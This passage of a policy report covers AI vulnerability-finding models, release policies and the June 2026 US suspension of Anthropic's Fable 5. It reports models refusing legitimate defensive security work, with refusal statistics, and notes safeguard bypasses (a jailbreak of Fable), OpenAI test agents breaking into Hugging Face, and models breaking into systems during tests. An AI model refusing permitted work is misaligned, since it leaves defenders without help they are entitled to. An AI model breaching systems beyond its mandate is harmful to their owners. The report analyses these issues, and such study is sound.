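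### When safeguards block defenders

People who can use a hosted model may still find that it refuses security work. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when its responders wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions after the break-in by OpenAI's test agents. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The team then finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending stolen credentials or attack data to an outside company.

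Hugging Face called this an asymmetry because safeguards blocked the defender while no usage policy bound the attacker. It added that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. The main attacker was an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards, so the attack did not depend on ordinary public access to a hosted model. Commey notes that Hugging Face did not name the providers that blocked it and that nobody compared the models under matched conditions. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct an urgent defense, but it does not show how often this happens.

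*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. The study used 2,390 requests that students made during a national competition in which they defended live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused none of the requests to analyze logs, but 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

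Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as comparable requests without them. They also refused students who said they had permission more often than other students, at 21.8% against 11.6%. When the researchers removed the statements of permission and submitted the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make them falsely.

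These results are a poor guide to today's refusal rates because the models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague advice as a refusal. The finding about permission remains relevant because a model cannot check a typed claim that the user is a defender. A trusted-access program separates defenders from attackers better because it checks identity outside the conversation. The study therefore supports careful vetting as much as it supports removing safeguards.

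Complaints about current models are similar but rest on individual accounts. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, reported the reaction to Claude Fable 5 in June. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch that Fable could treat a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and hand it to a weaker model. He suspected that certain keywords triggered this. Campbell and colleagues found that in the 2024 models, a request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than suspicious words did, so avoiding those words may not help. Anthropic has since relaxed some of Fable's restrictions, and wrote in October that it was still working to reduce false alarms for secure coding.

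Vetted users have complained too. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of TechCrunch reporting, describes people in the industry who got a full answer to a request one day and a refusal on another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A working exploit also shows whether a patch has fixed the flaw.

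Refusals slow defenders down, because an analyst whose model refuses a task must do it by hand. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, calls this a "safety penalty" that attackers do not face. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies to combine several models and to host open-weight ones themselves. If this continues, developers will no longer be able to monitor some legitimate security work. Better safeguards would not bring all of it back, because some companies also keep this work on their own machines to avoid leaking unknown flaws, which can be worth millions of dollars.

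Developers could reduce these drawbacks without removing their safeguards. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) criticizes bans on whole topics and proposes judging each request by its technical content. A developer would weigh how much the answer contributes to an attack, and how dangerous that attack is, against how useful the answer is for defense and how often legitimate users need it. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders whom the provider has already identified. It would cover one incident at a time, keep the work in an isolated space and log everything for later review.

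### A model of who gets delayed

Commey expresses the argument about delay mathematically. A developer already has a dual-use model and must decide how to release it, and three groups may use it. Sophisticated attackers can seek substitutes if the developer restricts the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many separate organizations and maintainers who protect software.

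The developer can choose one of four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or admits only approved users, with no planned public release.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets it later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** anyone can download the model immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** anyone can download it immediately with few safeguards.

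In the calculations, the defender-first window ends with the release of safeguarded open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead widened access to models they still host, so their policies combine parts of the first two options.

Under controlled access, attackers and defenders outside the program each look for a substitute. The time this takes is random, and each group tends to succeed at its own yearly rate, λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still lacking a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey assumes baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Because the times are random, defenders would still find a substitute first in about 42% of cases.

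To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time that each can expect to have a substitute and counts later years for less. The attackers' advantage under restriction is then:

A_S − A_D = (1/ρ) × [λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) − λ_D/(λ_D + ρ)]

The subscripts S and D stand for sophisticated attackers and defenders, and ρ is the discount rate on future years. The result is positive exactly when λ_S is larger than λ_D, so restriction favors sophisticated attackers over excluded defenders if the attackers tend to find substitutes faster. With the baseline rates and Commey's ρ of 0.35, the advantage is about 0.18 years of access, which is fairly small because the two assumed rates are close.

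A second calculation shows what immediate release adds for each group. It adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute anyway, so the gain depends on the chance that they would still lack one. After one year, the baseline rates give:

- Sophisticated attackers: e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39, or 39%
- Defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50, or 50%

If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, release is expected to add about 1.3 times as much ability to defenders as to attackers. This is the main quantitative support for wide access.

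The result is sensitive to the assumption that the model is equally useful to both sides. Commey's baseline elsewhere in the paper makes it somewhat more useful to attackers, with values of 1.10 for them and 0.95 for defenders. Multiplying the chances by these values gives gains of about 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders after one year. Attackers gain more from release over periods shorter than about seven months, because neither group has a substitute at the start and attackers can do more with the model.

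Opportunistic attackers are a larger problem for the argument. They have almost no other route to a comparable model, so their rate is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full ability. In the example with equal usefulness, they gain almost 100%, compared with 50% for defenders and 39% for sophisticated attackers. These percentages do not measure harm, since an unskilled attacker may accomplish much less with the same model than an expert. But comparing defenders only with the most capable attackers is not enough, because a restriction that barely slows a government could still stop a very large number of amateurs.

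### The chance of a useful head start

The same model gives the probability that a defender-first policy meets Commey's condition for a head start. If selected defenders deploy their protection at rate μ and the public release comes after τ years, that probability is:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Commey's baseline assumes a deployment rate of 2.5 a year, or an average of 4.8 months to deploy. With a one-year window, the formula gives 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)), or about 70%. The table repeats the calculation for slower defenders and other windows, keeping the attackers' rate at 0.95 a year. All the deployment rates and windows, here and in the table, are illustrative.

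| Defenders' average deployment time | Public release after 6 months | After 12 months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 year (μ = 1) | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 18% | 26% | 34% |

Deploying patches faster helps defenders much more than extending their period of exclusive access. Defenders who take two years on average have only a 34% chance of success even if the developer never releases the model, because attackers will probably find a substitute first. If attackers find substitutes faster, at a rate of 4 a year, these defenders succeed only 11% of the time with one year of exclusive access. A long period of exclusive access may therefore provide little protection if patching is slow.

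Even the 70% figure is probably too optimistic for a real program, because it treats all the selected defenders as one typical deployment and leaves out failed patches and model leaks by approved users. A program that succeeds by this measure also protects only what the selected defenders cover, so schools and small hospitals outside it could remain exposed.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey then gives each policy a single score that combines the benefits of access, the harm from both kinds of attacker and the lasting harm from releasing weights that nobody can recall. At the baseline values, the defender-first window, which gives selected defenders a period of access before everyone else, scores best at −1.07, just ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. The defender-first window ranks first even though attackers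 find substitutes faster than defenders in this baseline.

The ranking changes with the assumptions. Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of values. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights.

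Controlled access won 2.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, and 38.2% of the time in the quarter with the most. Supporters of wide access therefore need to show both that skilled attackers have other routes and that amateur attackers would do limited damage. They also need to show that defenders would start using a released model quickly. When Commey added delays between release and effective use, releasing safeguarded weights immediately beat the defender-first window only if defenders started using them before sophisticated attackers did.

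A developer cannot reverse an open release, so uncertainty about the facts is a reason for caution. But while the developer waits, defenders may suffer attacks that a wider release would have helped them prevent.

Nobody has measured the most important inputs. Estimates of how far open models trail the leading ones do not establish how quickly attackers and defenders get substitutes, because attackers have other routes and defenders may take months to adopt an existing model. Commey lists six missing quantities, including the time each group needs to get a substitute, the harm done by attackers who would have no model without a public release, and how often safeguards block legitimate work. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a single open-weight release by a competitor could reach both groups on the same day and remove much of the attackers'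 assumed advantage.

Because the best policy can change so easily, Commey recommends that developers revisit their decisions without waiting for the next generation of models. New foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models or a failure by selected defenders to deploy the protections they promised should each prompt a review.

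## The case for assessing whole systems rather than single models

Some researchers think the arguments for early access and for wide access are both wrong to treat the model as the thing to release or withhold. A model finds flaws as part of a system, which also includes a harness, a choice of targets, a budget and people who know what to look for. If these other parts supply much of the ability, restricting one model still leaves much of that ability available, because an attacker can put a good harness around a weaker model that anyone can get.

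Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that security companies that combine several models have already built their own harnesses to find bugs, write proofs of concept and analyze malware. Supporters of whole-system assessment want regulators and customers to assess the combined system, and some would require its builder to do so.

### An experiment with a very small model

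In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a system's success comes from its model. They used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer laptop. Its target was a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine vulnerabilities of different types. They also included safe code that looked suspicious, to mislead tools that only search for keywords.

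The full system ran seven copies of the model in different roles. Other components searched the source code for known patterns, ran the program on test inputs that the researchers had prepared by hand, and detected memory errors during execution. The system found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

The researchers then switched off the pattern search, the prepared inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels. The model had to pick out suspicious lines and write its own test inputs, which triggered none of the nine planted flaws. It did cite the vulnerable line for two flaws, but named the right type for only one of them.

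The harness clearly mattered. Pattern searches and prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine discoveries, and another component also found the one flaw credited to the model. Crediting the model with all nine would badly overstate its ability. But because the small model did so little, the experiment is weak evidence that attackers can do without a strong one.

The harness also depended on people who knew the answers. Riegler and colleagues revised it through five versions against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would work on unfamiliar software. One early version scored a false 100% because it read the flaws' labels from comments in the code.

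The researchers never varied the model's size, so they cannot say whether a stronger model would have found the flaws without the extra components, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models. Mythos Preview's results suggest that a stronger model depends less on extra components, since Anthropic described using a fairly simple harness to search OpenBSD.

### What a harness adds to stronger models

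Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a 2026 project that automatically searches for better harnesses. Its developers report that the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line benchmark tasks, depending on the harness. They then used AgentFlow with an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, two of which were critical.

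The browser result is strong evidence that people can make serious discoveries without a restricted model. But the search used 192 graphics processors for a week, an expense that a government could afford more easily than an amateur.

The range from 20% to 80% compares the worst harness with the best, so it overstates the effect of a typical change of harness. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated the usual effect from a public leaderboard of AI agents that fix software bugs. Among models that developers had run in several harnesses, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing of the two for 5%. These estimates are imprecise because only ten models and ten harnesses overlapped enough to compare. The harness's share could plausibly be from 2% to 39%.

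These were ordinary coding tasks, so the shares may differ in security work. The leaderboard also covers runs submitted from 2023 to 2026, and models improved a great deal in that time. Among models of similar age, the harness would probably explain more of the difference.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, studied the search for vulnerabilities directly, using a production codebase whose flaws were not public so that models could not recall published reports. They tested four models with a minimal prompt and with a richer version that included detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect. The table shows how much more each model found with the richer version, giving severe flaws more weight.

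| Model | Type | Increase in weighted findings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Small, open weights | 86% |
| GLM 5.1 | Mid-tier, open weights | 36% |
| Composer 2.5 | Strong, low cost | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Frontier | 2% |

Someone with only an open-weight model can recover part of the missing ability through a better harness, which makes restricted release less effective. But the strongest model needed almost no help from the harness, so releasing it widely would remove a barrier that now stops people who lack the expertise to build a harness. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a harness for research on automated penetration testing, describes how researchers replaced complex harnesses with simpler ones as models improved. The advantage of an elaborate harness may therefore be temporary.

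Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran 24 combinations of models and agent software on the same codebase. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws, but the best pair of runs found only 60.4% of them, and 14.3% were each found by only one model. Some models found about as much as frontier models at roughly a tenth of the cost. A defender may therefore gain more from several ordinary models than from access to one exceptional model, at least on code like this.

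### Recognizing a flaw and finding one

The best-known argument that systems matter comes from AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. In April its founder, Stanislav Fort, tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognized a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully, while another described the code as robust.

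Fort gave the models the vulnerable function itself, often with hints about what to consider. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* raises this objection and notes that many skeptics of Mythos relied on AISLE's claim. Fort acknowledged the limitation from the start but argued that a good harness would select the relevant code in much the same way.

However, selecting the code is a large part of the work. A system searching a whole codebase has to decide which code to examine and reject a great deal of sound code. When Fort gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function, most of them still reported a vulnerability, and only one judged it safe in all three runs. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of files, a search of 35,000 files would produce 350 false alarms. In *Ulysses* (2026), a study of automated exploit-building for web applications, the system succeeded on 4 of 25 applications when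 it had to locate the flaw itself, and on 10 when the researchers provided the location.

AISLE then scanned a whole codebase. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that used the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to examine every suitable source file in the FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines of code. All the experiments together cost less than $100. The scanner produced hundreds of candidate bugs that passed its own checks, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with help from coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and maintainers soon confirmed some of them. One was a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD was still assessing its severity. Fort expected this scanner to miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE's main system had found.

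A security researcher then independently tested the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reports that both models missed the showcased flaw at first. In repeated tests of the failed steps, one model caught the flaw in all 17 runs and the other in 11 of 14, so the first results were partly bad luck.

False alarms were a bigger problem. One run reported 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the showcased flaw. When clearbluejar added a step in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, the 30 findings fell to five. In separate tests, the new step kept the showcased flaw every time. Improving the harness therefore saved a lot of human review without changing the model.

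Together, these tests suggest that small models can recognize some important flaws, and that cheap systems can find real ones in large codebases if people or further checks remove the false alarms. They don't establish that small models can do what Mythos does. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that another researcher used commercial and open-weight models to reproduce some of the showcased discoveries and find new zero-days. The new zero-days are the better evidence because a researcher reproducing a published discovery already knows that a flaw exists.

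In Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE now makes the stronger claim that its full system matches Mythos at finding zero-days, though not at building exploits. The evidence is mostly public credit for discoveries. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, credited AISLE with finding five flaws in its April release and Anthropic with finding one of the same five.

These credits show that AISLE is very good at finding flaws, but they are a poor basis for comparing it with Mythos. The totals depend on where each team looked, how long it searched and how quickly it published, and AISLE had been working on OpenSSL since 2025. AISLE also combines proprietary models with others it has trained on its own security expertise. An attacker who downloads a small model does not get the rest of that system. And AISLE sells an alternative to Mythos, so it has an interest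 in this conclusion.

### Schneier's criticism

Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, helped spread AISLE's findings. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay on Schneier on Security, he and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had not published how often Mythos wrongly flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output. Without that rate, outsiders could not tell whether the model worked largely alone or needed skilled people to sort through its mistakes. Schneier and Lie also saw no reason to think Mythos was unique.

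They accepted restricted release, calling early access for large vendors sensible and writing that Anthropic appeared to be acting responsibly. But they expected Mythos to perform worst on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems and firmware for medical devices. An attacker who knew one of these fields well could supply the knowledge the model lacked. They therefore wanted structured access for academic researchers and specialists in such fields too, as well as independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

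In June, Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The post offers no comparison to support this. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic withholds its data is fair, but without the data the company's claim is hard to refute as well as to confirm. Three days later, Epoch AI reached the milder conclusion that Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits, but that higher spending might explain part of the rise in discovered flaws.

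### A duty to assess the system

A dispute in June shows why it matters for policy whether assessments cover single models or whole systems. According to Anthropic, the US directive that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Riegler and colleagues argue that there was no agreed way to measure how much the combination of model, prompt and task added to what was already available.

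They want evaluators to report a model's own contribution separately from the system's, for example by testing the model with and without the handcrafted parts. Whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do, usually the party that builds the harness, should be responsible for assessing the whole. Model developers cannot do this alone, because their tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone with a better harness or more computing power may get more out of it. Developers should therefore publish their test conditions along with their results, and test especially thoroughly before releasing open weights.

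European law already contains parts of this idea. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds a product from other people's components, including open-source ones, is responsible for the security of the whole product. The EU's AI Act fits less well because it assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers, and a harness builder may be none of these, particularly if it uses the system only internally. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training, and building a harness involves no training.

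Even with a new legal category, it would often be hard to identify the builder. AISLE published its scanner for anyone to use, and clearbluejar then changed the model and added a step. Under a test based on control, clearbluejar would probably count as the builder of the new system, although AISLE wrote most of the code and neither the company nor the researcher made the models. The author of a free harness may never learn which models other people use in it.

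Riegler and colleagues accept that attackers would ignore the duty, which they intend for evaluators, companies that integrate AI into their products, and others whose figures inform decisions about restriction or purchase. They consider restrictions on models necessary but insufficient. They also concede that their harness took months of expert work, so withholding a strong model may well stop a typical attacker. But they argue that states and organized criminals have the necessary expertise, and that published harnesses spread that expertise to others. There is still a strong reason to restrict models if amateurs could do a lot of harm, as in Commey's calculations.

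The researchers faced a similar choice about their own harness, which can help people test AI systems or attack them. They decided to release it openly but withhold some harmful model outputs, because restricted access would have made independent testing depend on the institutions being tested. They also judged that the release would add little to what attackers could already do.

Assessing whole systems could also justify wider access in some cases. Mythos 5 is less dangerous inside Claude Security, where customers cannot direct it, than when users can direct it themselves. A rating of the model alone would not reflect this difference.

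## The case for government control of release

Even after evaluators have assessed a model and its harness well, someone has to decide who may use them. For now, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly decide this for their own models. Supporters of government control think a company that profits from a model should not decide who may use it, because the decision affects power grids, banks and hospitals in every country. If attackers misuse the model, much of the damage falls on people who never bought it and had no say in its release.

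A government also has some advantages as a judge of risk. It can draw on secret intelligence about attackers and hold all developers to one rule, so that a cautious company does not lose customers to a careless one. Anthropic partly agrees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

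Opponents reply that governments tend to act slowly and, when they hurry, use whatever legal tool is available, even if it fits badly. A government may also want the capability for itself. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep some software flaws secret. In 2017 a group of hackers published an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept for its own use. A month later the WannaCry attack, which used the exploit, disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch by then, but many organizations had not installed it.

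The NSA already uses Anthropic's models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to put Mythos into operation. An agency has a conflict of interest if it depends on a model and also helps decide who else may have it, though this conflict is different from the developer's.

US government control of release would also leave part of the original complaint unresolved, because a hospital in Portugal has no more say over the US Commerce Department than it has over Anthropic.

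### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had already notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

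On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The company's side says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both models and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. He barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model without a license. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

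The ban on foreign access covered Anthropic's own employees as well as its customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide, and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the ban the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

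The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the NSA was among the users affected. On June 26 the government let about 100 US organizations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable stayed offline and Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait. Critics called the choice of "trusted" organizations unfair and opaque, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, but said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

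Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Before that, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported bypass, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. The verdict favors Anthropic, but if the company's account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick ordered the shutdown.

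### Two accounts of the trigger

The administration's main complaint was that Anthropic did not take the warning seriously. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the government had told Anthropic about the bypass and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had signed ten days earlier. Cooperation under that order, however, is voluntary.

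Officials and press reports gave other reasons too. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists unauthorized Chinese access among the reported concerns. One official told Axios that no other company's model had passed the level set by Mythos, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. These reasons call for different remedies. A developer can answer a bypass with better safeguards and Chinese access with stricter account checks, but a concern about the model's ability would require a review of every equally capable model. Because Lutnick's letter did not explain his reasons, Anthropic and its competitors had to guess which remedy he wanted.

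Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had also obtained code demonstrating an exploit, but every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

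The published evidence on the technical question favors Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied most of it. The administration's argument from caution is stronger. Fable was three days old, hundreds of millions of people could use it, and nobody could rule out that a small bypass would lead to a larger one. A short pause while testers checked would have been a reasonable request. This argument does not extend to Mythos 5. Its users were vetted partners who already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new.

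Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic also promised officials early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It agreed to share its threat reports with them before publication.

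This settlement put some of the burden on defenders. The new filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic and several partners have since begun work on a common scale for rating how severe a bypass is. Such a scale might have helped both sides on June 12.

### An awkward use of export law

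US export rules restrict some disclosures inside the country as well as what companies send abroad. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a foreign colleague, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's home country, called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department applied this idea to people who type requests into a model on Anthropic's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the deemed export rules cover foreigners' use of Fable. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has written that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Commerce could reply that foreign users might copy the model by distilling it. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished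 program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the department barred foreigners from every country. The letter did not specify what military intelligence use the models would serve. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

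Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all models against one standard, and whether it had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered questions about the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision was based on the department's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he cited CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the directive, and said the law did not require them to for this type of letter.

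The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the United States now has a kill switch for frontier AI but no settled doctrine for using it, according to Small Wars Journal. He noted that Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should have such a power, with protections against arbitrary use.

### The precedent of the Wassenaar controls

Governments had tried to apply export law to hacking tools before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each member controls the export of those goods through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added to the lists tools for "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defenses to take data or run someone else's instructions. European companies had sold such tools to governments that used them to spy on dissidents and journalists.

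The members tried to draft the rule narrowly. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, so the owner of an infected laptop could take it across a border without breaking the law.

Security researchers objected most to the word "technology". A researcher who reports a serious flaw to a foreign software maker often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, companies warned that they might need a license to discuss a flaw with their own foreign employees, or to send a penetration testing tool to an office abroad. Waiting for a license could leave users exposed during an attack. Because the legal position was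 too complicated, HP withdrew that year as a sponsor of a contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate flaws so that makers can fix them.

Commerce received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and dropped the draft. The United States then renegotiated with the other members, with Moussouris among the technical experts on its delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the software controls to tools that command and control intrusion software, and excluded ordinary updates. The revised US rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

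Commerce repeated part of the mistake in June 2026. Its directive made no exception for defensive work and again treated a conversation with a foreign colleague as a possible export. In 2015 the department had published a draft, so researchers found the problem before any US rule bound them. Anthropic, by contrast, received its letter on a Friday afternoon and had to comply at once. An eight-year process would be far too slow for AI models, which can become obsolete within months. A public rule with an exception for defenders, adopted before the next emergency, would avoid both problems.

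In one respect, a hosted model is easier to control than the knowledge Wassenaar's members struggled to regulate, which thousands of researchers already had and needed to share. The model sits on servers that one company controls, so a government can stop its use within hours. The government loses that advantage once the developer publishes the model's weights.

### US powers since June

Officials accused Anthropic of failing to honor the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that sets out a voluntary process for giving the government early access to models. The order, which Trump signed on June 2, requires agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to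 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order rules out mandatory licensing of new models, but two of its provisions could help defenders whom the developers' own programs neglect. One directs agencies to make cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The other creates a clearinghouse where government and industry check reported flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. A government is better placed than any single developer to do this work because it can bring competitors together and pay for repairs that no customer would buy.

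In practice, companies are under some pressure to follow the voluntary route. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not. One person familiar with the June directive described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Such a regime has the main drawback of licensing, since a company may not dare to release a model without approval, but lacks the published criteria and appeals that would make approval fair. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump, on behalf of a group of organizations, to publish the framework for these reviews. The tests may have to stay secret because they could reveal what the NSA can do, but that does not justify hiding the procedure.

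The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Trump signed it with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways, after several models had done so during tests.

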